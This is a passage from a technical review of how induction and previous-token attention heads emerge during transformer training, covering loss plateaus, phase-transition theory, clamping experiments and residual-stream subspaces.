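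$$\text{attention progress} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}$$

The absolute values are necessary because attention weights can be negative without the softmax. The measure rises from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, much more smoothly than accuracy. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly moves, but attention progress rises noticeably, and both the repetition and the collapse begin to fade.

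This could still be a side effect of some other change, so they altered attention directly. When they multiplied the attention to the correct positions by 10 from the first step, the average cosine peaked briefly at only about 0.6, and the model learned the task sooner. Starting the same intervention at step 25, 50 or 75 made the cosine drop at once. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 instead lengthened both the plateau and the collapse.

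In a second experiment, they took the attention weights and embeddings from a fully trained model, held them fixed, and trained the rest from scratch. The plateau disappeared. Fixing only the query and key weights of the head let the average cosine rise to about 0.45. Fixing its value and output weights as well kept the cosine to about 0.15, so what the head writes also contributes to the collapse. But when they started with a fully trained MLP, or with fully trained embeddings and readout, the model still went through a long plateau and a strong collapse.

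Slow learning of attention therefore causes most of the plateau on this task. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in another one-layer transformer, where the early fall in loss came almost entirely from parameters outside the attention layer and a long plateau followed.

The moving-window sum differs from induction in that the model never has to find an earlier copy of a token, and a single layer is enough. Which tokens the model should attend to depends only on their position, so the task is more like learning a previous-token head than learning the whole induction circuit. Unlike copying, it also requires addition modulo 17. When Gopalani and Hu trained models just to copy the input sequence, the plateau was very short and the collapse much milder.

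The collapse does not depend on the unusual architecture. It also occurred with softmax attention, where the plateau was longer, and in models with several heads or with two, four or six layers. In the deeper models it was mild after the early layers and strongest after the last one. The part of the residual stream where a previous-token head writes may therefore be much less affected than the final vectors. In induction too, attention can probably improve while the loss barely moves, and a large shared component can probably hide differences between positions.

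### The first steps of language models

Language models go through a similar collapse. Gopalani and Hu had checkpoints of four Pythia models (14 million to 2.8 billion parameters) generate eight tokens for each of 100 questions from a science test, then compared the last-layer vectors used to produce those tokens. The average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 in the untrained models and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at the first available checkpoint, step 150, and had fallen to about 0.43 by step 600.

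Repetitive output may explain part of this. An early checkpoint often outputs a string of identical tokens, such as line breaks, and identical input tokens tend to produce similar vectors. But sampling the tokens at random gave similar results, so always picking the most likely token is not the whole explanation.

The timing of the collapse matters more for induction. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used steps 1,400 to 1,500 as the window in which induction heads emerge in Pythia-14M. If the collapse fades as quickly there as it does in OLMo-2, it will be largely over before the induction circuit forms. Probes fitted at step 10 and step 1,000 both come before the transition, but the vectors they are fitted to may be very different. The later probe is better suited to studying the effect of induction heads.

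### Sudden or gradual?

Hidden progress is harder to find in tasks closer to induction. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained transformers on a minimal task of that kind. The previous-token score and the induction score both stayed near chance throughout the plateau, then rose sharply to almost 1 exactly when the loss dropped.

But the scores measure attention *after* the softmax, which can hide steady change. Suppose a head attends over 1,000 positions, and the right position has an attention score $s$ higher than the other 999. The weight on the right position is

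$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + 999}$$

The attention weight is about 2% when $s$ is 3, 13% when $s$ is 5, 52% when $s$ is 7 and 89% when $s$ is 9. If $s$ grew at a constant rate, the weight would stay low for a long time and then rise sharply. Researchers who want to know whether a circuit is forming should therefore also track the scores before the softmax.

A model's circuits can also change suddenly while its accuracy rises smoothly. When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads, accuracy on their task rose smoothly, without clear phases. One head settled on a circuit that ignores the context, while the other moved toward the full-context circuit. At around step 30,000, the second head passed through a stage resembling the semi-context circuit, which was not visible in the accuracy curve.

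*Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that the training data steadily pushes the model towards forming induction heads. For each training sample, it estimated how a head's behaviour would change if that sample counted slightly more. The most influential 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence, and many were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. Removing the most influential samples delayed the heads' formation and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores either way.

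The paper concludes that induction heads form by "steady accumulation", with a spontaneous transition once the model has seen enough tokens. The even spread of influential samples is weak evidence for this. Training data is normally shuffled, so useful samples would be spread evenly whether the circuit grew gradually or suddenly. A more informative test replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier and later periods. These replacements all worked better than random ones, so the model did not need anything special from that window.

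The experiment that masked 95% of samples supports the same conclusion, but the remaining 5% may have been enough to keep the circuit growing. A Pythia training step covers about 2 million tokens, so that 5% still contains about 100,000 tokens, with plenty of repetition. The result does not show how far the weights had already moved toward the circuit before the window began.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, offer a mathematical reason to expect a real jump. They studied the first half of the induction circuit, in which a head copies the previous token. Their model has a single layer with a single head, and the training labels tell it directly to output the previous token at every position. For a sequence of length $L$, they derive a probability distribution over attention patterns, given the training data and a prior that favours small weights.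 With softmax attention, they reduce the pattern to one number $s$:

$$A = (1-s)\,\frac{\mathbf 1}{L} + s\,G$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones, so the first term is uniform attention, and $G$ attends only to the previous token. The head averages over the whole sequence when $s$ is 0, as in the unigram strategy, and copies perfectly when $s$ is 1.

More training data favours copying, while the prior penalises the large score differences that copying needs. This produces two solutions, one near uniform attention and one near copying. At a critical amount of data they are equally good, and beyond it the best solution jumps from the first to the second, which physicists call a first-order transition. With 5 possible tokens and sequences of length 25, the jump occurs at about 300 training sequences, both in the theory and in trained networks. The critical amount grows roughly as $L\ln^2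 L$.

With linear attention, the theory instead predicts that uniform attention appears first, growing continuously from zero once there is enough data (a second-order transition). Copying should then gradually replace it as the amount of data increases. Networks trained in the usual way also followed this prediction closely.

The derivation assumes a very wide network, long sequences, strong regularisation and independent random tokens. Its transition occurs as the amount of training data changes, not over the course of training. Each point on the curve is a separate network trained to completion on a fixed dataset, so the theory describes which solution is best, not how one network gets from uniform attention to copying.

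Lavie and colleagues conclude that models with softmax attention show no sign of copying before it appears. Gopalani and Hu measured gradual progress, but in a model with linear attention, so their result doesn't contradict this conclusion. The odd-even pattern is harder to reconcile with it, because the pattern appeared shortly before the drop in Edelman and colleagues' models, which use softmax. The data may explain the difference. In a Markov chain, the token three steps back helps predict the next one, so a half-formed previous-token head is already useful. It has no such benefit when tokens are independent. Nearby tokens in natural text are often correlated, so an early signal is more plausible there than in the theory.

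## Which part of the circuit forms first

Researchers often call previous-token heads a prerequisite for induction heads. This can mean that the finished circuit needs a previous-token head, that the previous-token head must be fully formed before an induction head can develop, or that its formation triggers the phase change. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

The evidence that induction depends on information about the preceding token is strongest for the finished circuit, since one-layer models improved their use of context only once smeared keys supplied that information. But no particular head is essential. In the small transformer studied in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough to lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. A circuit can also work without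 a previous-token head if it uses a duplicate-token head, which passes on a position instead of a token.

### The order in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. Two of its first-layer heads became previous-token heads, and two of its second-layer heads became induction heads.

| Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|
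| 0–900 | The model learns which tokens commonly follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Position information starts to matter, and the model learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token scores rise |
| 8,500–17,000 | Previous-token scores keep rising, prefix-matching scores rise, and in-context learning improves |

Previous-token attention began rising about 2,000 steps before the prefix-matching scores here, but it did not finish first. Its rise lasted 10,500 steps, and the prefix-matching scores were also rising for 8,500 of them. The induction heads were therefore developing while the previous-token heads were still forming.

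Both halves of the circuit began to form earlier. Between steps 900 and 6,500, some first-layer heads already attended slightly more to the previous token, and the weights of the future induction heads began to line up with the output of the future previous-token heads. If we used only attention scores, we would date the start of the circuit too late.

### A coefficient that falls while the circuit forms

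Hoogland and colleagues found their stage boundaries with the local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Suppose the weights $w^*$ sit at a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

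The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and $m$ only affects the logarithmic correction. With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the values of $w$ with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum run from $-\sqrt\epsilon$ to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter near the minimum, $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. The coefficient therefore measures complexity, a bit like a count of the parameters that affect the loss.

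To estimate the coefficient, the researchers ran noisy gradient descent near a checkpoint and measured the average rise in loss. A small rise means a low coefficient.

The coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the previous-token heads were forming. This is odd because one would expect a model to become more complex as it acquires a mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, but they leave the cause open. For a second model, trained on linear regression, they explain that a coefficient can fall when a head always ignores certain tokens, because some of its weights stop affecting the output. By their reasoning, this can't explain the fall in the language model, because nearly every token is the previous token of some position, so a previous-token head doesn't consistently ignore any token. The coefficient may also have fallen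 because heads that settle on one position become less sensitive to small changes in their attention scores.

The usual theory does little to explain the fall in the coefficient. It describes training as a trade-off between loss and complexity, and its standard examples are transitions in which the loss drops and the coefficient rises. A fall in the coefficient would also be favourable in this trade-off, but Hoogland and colleagues know of no full account of such stages. The coefficient is also strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint in mid-training is not. Still, the estimates were stable, and five runs with different random seeds all went through the same first four stages. The dip can therefore be used to locate when the model changes, though so far it helps little in identifying what changes.

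### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

If forming previous-token attention triggers the phase change, a model that has this attention from the first step should have no plateau. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* tested this by clamping, or overwriting chosen activations with the correct values throughout training while the rest of the network learns as usual.

Each training sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model has to give the label that went with it. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. The clamping runs kept only the second-layer head that learned fastest.

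| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Much the same |
| Previous-token attention and the copying of that token | Matching, and copying the label to the output | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | The first layer's part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
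| The first layer's part and output copying | Matching | Nearly smooth exponential fall |
| The first layer's part and matching | Output copying | Smooth exponential fall |

The phase change still occurred when the model was given perfect previous-token attention, so the formation of that attention can't be the trigger on this task. The plateau shrank as the researchers supplied more of the circuit, and disappeared only when the model had just one part left to learn. They conclude that each of three parts (the first layer's part, matching and output copying) is learned smoothly on its own, and that the sudden change comes from their interaction.

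A toy model shows how this can happen. The team's version uses vectors, but single numbers are enough. Let three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ learn to have a product of 1:

$$\mathcal L = \tfrac12(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

Each of the three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.01, that product is 0.0001, so they barely change at first and take about 98 units of time to reach one half. With $c$ clamped at 1, the other two take about 4 units. With $b$ and $c$ both clamped at 1, $a$ takes only 0.7 units and there is no plateau. None of the three is the trigger, because the growth of each depends on the other two.

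The part of the circuit that delays it most depends on the data. Increasing the number of character classes made matching take longer to learn, but not output copying. Increasing the number of labels made copying much harder and did not affect matching. Both delayed the phase change in the full model, but the loss curve alone could not have shown that the causes differed.

### Freezing layers

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) asked which weights can learn while others stay fixed. Their sequences imitate Shakespeare's text one character at a time, but a few trigger characters are treated differently. For each sequence, the researchers choose a random successor for each trigger, and it follows that trigger every time. If "a" is a trigger and its successor is "q", the model can predict the "q" reliably only by looking back to an earlier "a". With a fixed set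 of triggers, an ordinary two-layer transformer got over 99% of these predictions right, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

They then simplified the model and trained only three matrices: the attention matrix of each layer and the output matrix of the second layer, which turns a retrieved character into a prediction. Everything else kept its random starting values, including the matrices that determine what the first layer writes. In high dimensions, a random matrix sends different embeddings to nearly perpendicular vectors, so the first layer can already write a distinct vector for every character and only has to learn which positions to attend to.

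They tracked each matrix by counting how often its highest-scoring association was correct, and they froze different matrices for the first 300 iterations. The attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen, but the output matrix still learned the right associations while the attention matrices were frozen.

An untrained head attends almost equally to every position, so the output matrix receives little more than an average of the context. When a trigger repeats, its successor is certain to be in that context, while other characters are no more common than usual. The average therefore contains slightly more of the correct character than usual. This excess is too small for accurate predictions but large enough to train the output matrix. Once the output matrix works, attending to the right position lowers the loss, so the attention matrices receive a useful gradient.

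The second layer's attention matrix learned more easily with the first layer's frozen than the first layer's did with the second's frozen. Training both together seemed to help. Bietti and colleagues also proved, for a simplified setting, that three gradient steps are enough to build the circuit, first on the output matrix, then on second-layer attention and finally on first-layer attention. The theorem prescribes this order, so it doesn't establish whether ordinary training follows it.

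The first-layer head learned to attend to the previous token much faster at the first 64 positions of the 256-character sequences than at later ones. The first occurrence of a trigger usually comes early, and the model only needs to find that one. A previous-token score averaged over the whole context would understate this early progress.

### Deriving the order

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the order in which the parts form from gradient descent instead of prescribing it. Their model is given $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again, whose label it has to output. The model has two layers with one head each, and $28D^2$ weights if the vectors have length $D$. They proved that if the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training moves the weights within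 only 19 dimensions. In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large, and a model that could learn only these three behaved almost identically to the full model.

The three numbers have simple meanings:

- $\alpha$ is how strongly each label attends to the item just before it, which is the previous-token head's job.
- $\beta$ is how strongly the final item attends to positions where the first layer has written the same item, which is the matching step.
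- $\gamma$ is how strongly the model outputs whatever the second layer retrieves.

For the proof, Muşat and colleagues assume that all items, labels and position vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, that the final item always repeats the last pair, and that no position attends to itself. The last label then attends to its item with weight

$$p = \frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha + 2N - 2}$$

The final item gives this label an attention score of $\beta p$, and gives the other $2N-1$ positions a score of zero. With $s = e^{\beta p}$, the right label receives a share $s/(s+2N-1)$ of the attention, and the squared error is

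$$\mathcal L = 1 - \frac{2\gamma s}{s+2N-1} + \gamma^2\,\frac{s^2+2N-1}{(s+2N-1)^2}$$

All three numbers start at zero, so $s = 1$ and both heads attend uniformly. The rate of change of $\gamma$ is then

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \frac{1-\gamma}{N}$$

and $\gamma$ reaches 1/2 after a time of $N \ln 2$. As in the experiments of Bietti and colleagues, the output learns from an average of the whole context, of which the right label makes up one part in $2N$. This hardly shows in the loss, which falls from 1 to $1 - 1/(2N)$. With 16 pairs, that is a drop of 3%.

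With $\gamma$ close to 1 and $N$ large, the other two numbers follow

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{e^\alpha}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

Matching can therefore start while $\alpha$ is still zero. A first-layer head that attends equally to everything before it still copies a little of the right item into the last label. The signal is very weak because the item makes up about $1/(2N)$ of what the first layer writes at that label, and the label gets about $1/(2N)$ of the second layer's attention. The $N^2$ comes from multiplying these two fractions.

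Previous-token attention can't start this way, because its growth rate contains the factor $\beta$. If nothing in the second layer uses what the first layer writes, better attention in the first layer doesn't lower the loss. Early on, the equations give $\alpha \approx \beta^2/2$, so $\alpha$ is only about 1/8 when $\beta$ reaches 1/2, after about $0.96N^2$ units of time. $\alpha$ reaches 1/2 after about $1.7N^2$. Muşat and colleagues proved the general result that output forms first, in a time of order $N$, followed by matching and then previous-token attention, both in times of order $N^2$. Their training runs with different numbers of pairs agreed with these predictions.

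The quadratic delay doesn't carry over directly to language models. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula, the number of training tokens grows as the 0.38th power of context length. Each training step covers more tokens when the context is longer, so the number of steps goes down. One likely reason for the difference is that the theoretical task has a single prediction per sequence, while a longer stretch of real text contains more predictions and more repetition to learn from.

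Gautam Reddy proposed a model with three parameters in 2023. According to Muşat and colleagues, these correspond exactly to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but Reddy wrote them directly into the attention scores. Muşat and colleagues start from full weight matrices and show how gradient descent arrives at the same three quantities. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* presents its three parts as a different set from Reddy's, found by intervening on training instead of tracking measurements. The two sets still look closely related, since each has a first-layer part, a matching part and an output part.

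### Why the measured order looks different

Previous-token attention rises before prefix matching in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, but it comes last in the theorem. Much of this conflict arises because the theorem is about weights, while Hoogland and colleagues measured attention after the softmax.

In the theoretical model, the exact growth rates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ tie the two together throughout training:

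$$e^\alpha - 1 + (2N-2)\,\alpha = (N-1)\,\beta^2$$

Each value of $\beta$ therefore goes with one value of $\alpha$, and it is easy to work out what the attention scores would show. With 100 pairs:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Attention from the last label to its item | Attention from the final item to the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 9% | 0.6% |
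| 5 | 3.4 | 43% | 2% |
| 7 | 5.0 | 85% | 26% |
| 8 | 6.8 | 94% | 75% |

Matching starts to develop in the weights before previous-token attention does. By the theorem's definition, all three parts have emerged by the second row, although neither head attends to the right place much more than an untrained one would at that point. On a plot of attention scores, the order is reversed, and the previous-token head is mostly formed before the induction head's pattern is visible.

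Real text adds another reason for previous-token attention to develop early. In English, knowing the previous token is useful by itself, whereas in the tasks of Bietti and of Muşat and their colleagues it helps only if a later head uses it for matching. For example, the tokeniser of Hoogland and colleagues splits "Linux" into "L", "in" and "ux". After "in" alone, "ux" is an unlikely guess, but after "L" and "in" it is a good one. A head that copies the previous token lets the readout use both tokens without an induction head. Hoogland and colleagues think that previous-token heads may already contribute when the model learns such common sequences, between steps 900 and 6,500. A half-formed previous-token head also helps on Edelman and colleagues' Markov chains.

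The initial weights also matter. The theorem assumes that all weights start at zero, so each head attends equally to all available tokens. In a real network, the initial weights are random, and some heads may attend slightly more to recent tokens from the start.

The equations also suggest why clamping previous-token attention made so little difference in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* If the first-layer head attends perfectly from the start, $\beta$ begins to grow at a rate of about $\gamma/N$ instead of $\gamma/(2N^2)$, and the whole circuit forms in time of order $N$ instead of $N^2$. This is much faster when $N$ is 100, but the clamping experiment had only two pairs. An untrained head there already puts half its attention on the previous token at the first label and a quarter at the second, so perfect attention is at most a fourfold improvement. It should speed up formation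 far more in long contexts, which fits the earlier phase change that Olsson and colleagues saw with smeared keys.

Matching can begin when the previous-token head is only partly formed, and in some settings even when it is untrained. Matching then strengthens the training signal to the first layer, and the resulting changes there make matching easier. Because of this feedback, neither head alone should be described as the trigger.

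### Models with a billion parameters

Xu compared three larger models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, at up to ten checkpoints each. OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of its parameters for any one token. To classify a head, Xu divided its attention to the relevant position by its typical attention to other positions. The table gives the number of training tokens at the first checkpoint where each milestone appears.

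| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads (ratio of 50 or more) | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 30 previous-token heads (ratio of 30 or more) | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |

The table gives little evidence about the order in which the parts of one circuit form. The milestones coincide in two of the models, and in OLMo the previous-token heads seem to come much later. But a circuit needs only one previous-token head, and OLMo could easily have had a few good ones by 23 billion tokens. In Pythia, the checkpoint before 6 billion tokens is at about 1 billion, so any changes in between look simultaneous. OLMoE's public checkpoints start too late to show any order.

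Another measurement changes before the induction pattern appears. Xu recorded each head's output at the second copy of a repeated token in 2,000 random sequences and calculated the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions over which the outputs spread. For Pythia's strongest induction head, the participation ratio rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, when the head still paid less attention to the correct position than to other positions. Its attention ratio was 4 at 1.07 billion tokens and reached 172 at 6.3 billion.

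In all ten final induction heads that Xu examined in the three models, the participation ratio rose before the head passed the attention threshold, meaning that the head's outputs became more varied before it attended to the right place. The same rise occurred in heads that later lost the pattern, so it doesn't predict which heads will remain induction heads.

Many early induction heads later lost that role. Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads in either set were in both (0.33 for Pythia and OLMo, 0.29 for OLMoE). The two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from attention ratios of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. One of Pythia's final induction heads was missing from the first set and finished with a ratio of 113. In OLMo, the set gained heads but lost none. Each set has only a few heads, so a single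 head changes the overlap a lot, but the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 with other thresholds.

A head that loses the induction pattern may still be part of the circuit. Xu removed groups of such heads and found that induction still relied on those that had become duplicate-token heads, but no longer needed those that had become attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text. A list of heads with high prefix-matching scores would leave out the duplicate-token heads.

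*What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes a small transformer in which several second-layer heads became induction heads, and their effects added up. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1%, because the others together could compensate. A model with just one working second-layer head could still learn the task, but more slowly. When a network has extra induction heads, the first to complete the circuit need not be the one that performs induction later.

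### Competing circuits

Induction also competes with memorisation. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extended the low-dimensional analysis to tasks where many tokens have a usual partner that the model can memorise. In the paper's two-layer model, the weights for memorised partners grew well before any of the three parts of the induction circuit.

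Memorising takes away much of the reason to learn induction, because predictions that are already right produce almost no gradient. Let $f_r$ be the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and $f_v$ the chance that a common token has an unusual successor in the current text. Once memorisation is complete, the gradient on the induction circuit shrinks by a factor of

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

If 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens have an unusual successor 20% of the time, the factor is 0.28. Repetition has the opposite effect, making the gradient about $b$ times as large if the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long context. The phase change can therefore come early or late for reasons unrelated to previous-token heads.

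A transformer with three layers of one head each has three possible induction circuits, because any two heads can form one. Musat and colleagues varied the initial values of two weights and recorded which of the three circuits formed. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly layer 2 matches against layer 1's output, and $\beta''$ sets how strongly layer 3 matches against layer 2's output.

A large initial $\beta''$ tended to favour the circuit in layers 2 and 3, as expected. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 did better with a large $\beta$, although it doesn't use that weight, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both weights to be large, although it uses only $\beta$. Musat and colleagues tentatively suggest that the circuits help and hinder one another. The two that use layer 1 share its previous-token head, so they can grow together, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer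 2 for a different job. A large $\beta''$ may strengthen that circuit just enough to suppress the one in layers 1 and 3, which makes it easier for the one in layers 1 and 2 to form.

In this model, the initial matching weights of a later head can determine which earlier head becomes the previous-token head. If $\beta''$ is large enough for the circuit in layers 2 and 3 to form first, layer 2 learns to attend to the previous token. With other starting values, layer 2 becomes the induction head.

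## The new directions written into the residual stream

The previous-token head and the induction head both write copies of tokens into the residual stream. To compare the stream before and after the phase change, we need to know where these copies go and whether they displace anything already there.

### Four subspaces in a small trained model

Besides the simplified model in their theorem, Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on the same task, with eight item-label pairs in each sequence. This transformer has two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs, a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and 32 position vectors. Its residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, far more than the task needs.

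Write $e$ for a token embedding, $u$ for a position vector, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the output-value matrices of the first and second heads. The stream only ever contains combinations of these vectors:

| Subspace | Vectors | What it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $e$, $u$ | The current token and its position |
| First head's output | $W_1 e$, $W_1 u$ | The token and position the first head attended to |
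| Second head's output | $W_2 e$, $W_2 u$ | The token and position the second head attended to |
| Passed-on output | $W_2 W_1 e$, $W_2 W_1 u$ | What the first head had written at the position the second head attended to |

Each subspace has at most 64 dimensions, one for each token and each position. Together they take up at most 256 of the 2,048 dimensions, and the rest of the stream stays empty.

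Musat and colleagues extend this count to larger models. Information can pass through a layer unchanged or through one of its $H$ heads, so $L$ layers allow $(H+1)^L$ routes, each with its own set of directions. Two layers with one head each give four routes, and two layers with eight heads each give 81. One route always leaves the original embedding unchanged.

Because the model only uses these vectors, one can rewrite every weight matrix in terms of them and see what each entry does. The first layer's query-key matrix splits into four blocks (a token or a position for the query, and likewise for the key). The second layer's has 16 blocks, and the readout has eight. In each matrix, Muşat and colleagues found a single dominant block:

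| Matrix | Large entries | Pattern in the block | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, query-key | $u_i^\top W_{QK}^{(1)} u_j$ for $j = i-1$ | Subdiagonal | Attends to the previous position |
| Second layer, query-key | $e_a^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_1 e_b$ for $a = b$ | Diagonal | Matches the current token with a copied one |
| Readout | Score of token $a$ given $W_2 e_b$, for $a = b$ | Diagonal | Outputs the token the second head copied |

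A subdiagonal is the line of entries just below the diagonal, so it pairs each position with the one before it. The other entries are small, and Muşat and colleagues attribute the remaining noise to random initialisation and training on random batches.

Their theorem gives the same picture for the simplified model, where each head appends its output to the stream instead of adding it. The stream doubles in width at every layer, and the four subspaces can't overlap. With the query's original token, original position, copied token and copied position as rows, and the same four for the key as columns, the second layer's matrix has the form

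$$W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} \cdot & 0 & \beta I & 0 \\ 0 & \cdot & 0 & \cdot \\ \cdot & 0 & \cdot & 0 \\ 0 & \cdot & 0 & \cdot \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\beta$ is the matching strength from their equations for the order of emergence, and the dots are blocks that could grow but stay small in practice. The proof uses a symmetry of the training data, whose distribution doesn't change when all the item and label vectors are rotated together. The average gradient therefore can't favour any token direction, and the only matrices that meet this condition for every rotation are multiples of the identity.

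*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) provides evidence for the block structure on a different task. It derives a second-layer matrix with two large blocks, and the trained transformers developed that structure with sequences of both 32 and 128 tokens.

### An example with four tokens

Take the sequence A B C A, after which the induction rule predicts B. If both heads attend perfectly, the vector at the final A ends up as

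$$x_4 = (e_A + u_4) + W_1(e_C + u_3) + W_2(e_B + u_2) + W_2 W_1(e_A + u_1)$$

with one bracket for each subspace. The readout needs only $W_2 e_B$. The last bracket is redundant, because it encodes the token that came before the copied one. By the induction rule that is always the current token, so the stream now holds A twice, in two different sets of directions.

Early in training the heads attend imperfectly. Let $p$ be the strength with which the previous-token head writes A's identity at B. Suppose that the final A gives B a matching score of $6p$ and gives the other three positions, including itself, a score of 0. Its attention to B is then

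$$\frac{e^{6p}}{e^{6p} + 3}$$

| Strength $p$ | Score at B | Attention to B | Tokens in the second head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 B, 0.50 A, 0.25 C |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 B, 0.19 A, 0.10 C |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 B, 0.03 A, 0.02 C |
| 1 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 B, traces of A and C |

The copy of A at B grows in proportion to $p$, but the second head's output does not. The first third of that growth raises attention to B by 46 percentage points, and the last third by only 4. In such a short sequence, a weak copy in the first head's subspace is enough to produce most of the change in the second head's output.

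The circuit looks more effective on a short sequence than it would on a long one, though. With 1,000 positions instead of four, even a score of 6 would give the right position only 29% of the attention.

Setting the other scores to 0 also leaves out a problem at the first A. No token comes before it, so the first head can attend only to that A and writes a copy of A there. The final A would then match the first A as well as it matches B, and at $p = 1$ each would get half the attention. Putting a start-of-sequence token in front avoids this, because the first A then receives a copy of that token. A half-trained first head would also leave weaker copies of A at C and at the final A. The example also ignores normalisation and any overlap between the vectors, both of which matter more in real models.

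### The bridge between the two heads

The second head can match tokens only if its keys depend on the directions the first head writes to. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, call this shared part of the stream a bridge subspace and track how it forms in a small model.

The model has two attention layers of one head each, no MLPs, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Each 64-token training sequence contains two copies of a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens, with random tokens around them. At first the model only learns which tokens are common. At around step 2,000 it learns to copy, and its error falls sharply, even on longer segments with a different mix of tokens.

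Song and colleagues measured the fit between the heads in two ways. The diagonal score measures how close the token-matching product $M = W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ is to a multiple of the identity:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean of the diagonal entries} - \text{mean of all entries}}{\text{standard deviation of all entries}}$$

An exact multiple of the identity in 64 dimensions scores 7.9, and a random matrix scores close to 0.

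The ten directions in which the first head writes most strongly span one subspace, and the ten to which the second head's keys are most sensitive span another. The subspace matching score is the highest cosine between any vector in the first subspace and any vector in the second.

Both scores rose abruptly around step 2,000, as the model learned to copy. Until then, the two subspaces were about as poorly matched as in an untrained network. When the repeated segments came from a pool of only 100, the model memorised them without learning the copying rule, and the scores developed very differently. So the jump is specific to learning to copy rather than an effect of training in general.

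The matching score is not very sensitive to a weak early alignment, because it uses only the best-matched pair of directions, which can score high by chance. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces typically score about 0.67 in a 64-dimensional stream, compared with only about 0.2 in 768 dimensions. Song and colleagues also took the root mean square over all ten matched pairs, for which chance is about 0.4. The curves looked similar, so the jump is real. It could still have begun gradually, as in the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, where the weights began to line up well before the attention patterns appeared.

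### Keeping or removing the bridge

Larger models have many previous-token and induction heads, and each pair could communicate through its own subspace of the residual stream. To test this, Song and colleagues shuffled the query-key matrices among the induction heads of trained models, including GPT-2. The models still copied about as well as before. When the researchers instead replaced these matrices with ones from randomly chosen other heads, copying got much worse. Shuffling the output-value matrices among the previous-token heads gave a similar result. The heads in each group are roughly interchangeable, which would be surprising if each pair used a separate subspace.

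They then estimated the common subspace by stacking the query-key matrices of the induction heads and extracting the strongest key directions. In GPT-2 they used 50 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Let the columns of $V$ be these 50 directions. They edited a quarter of all the heads, those with the highest induction scores, in one of two ways:

$$\text{keep: } W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK} V V^\top \qquad\qquad \text{remove: } W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}(I - V V^\top)$$

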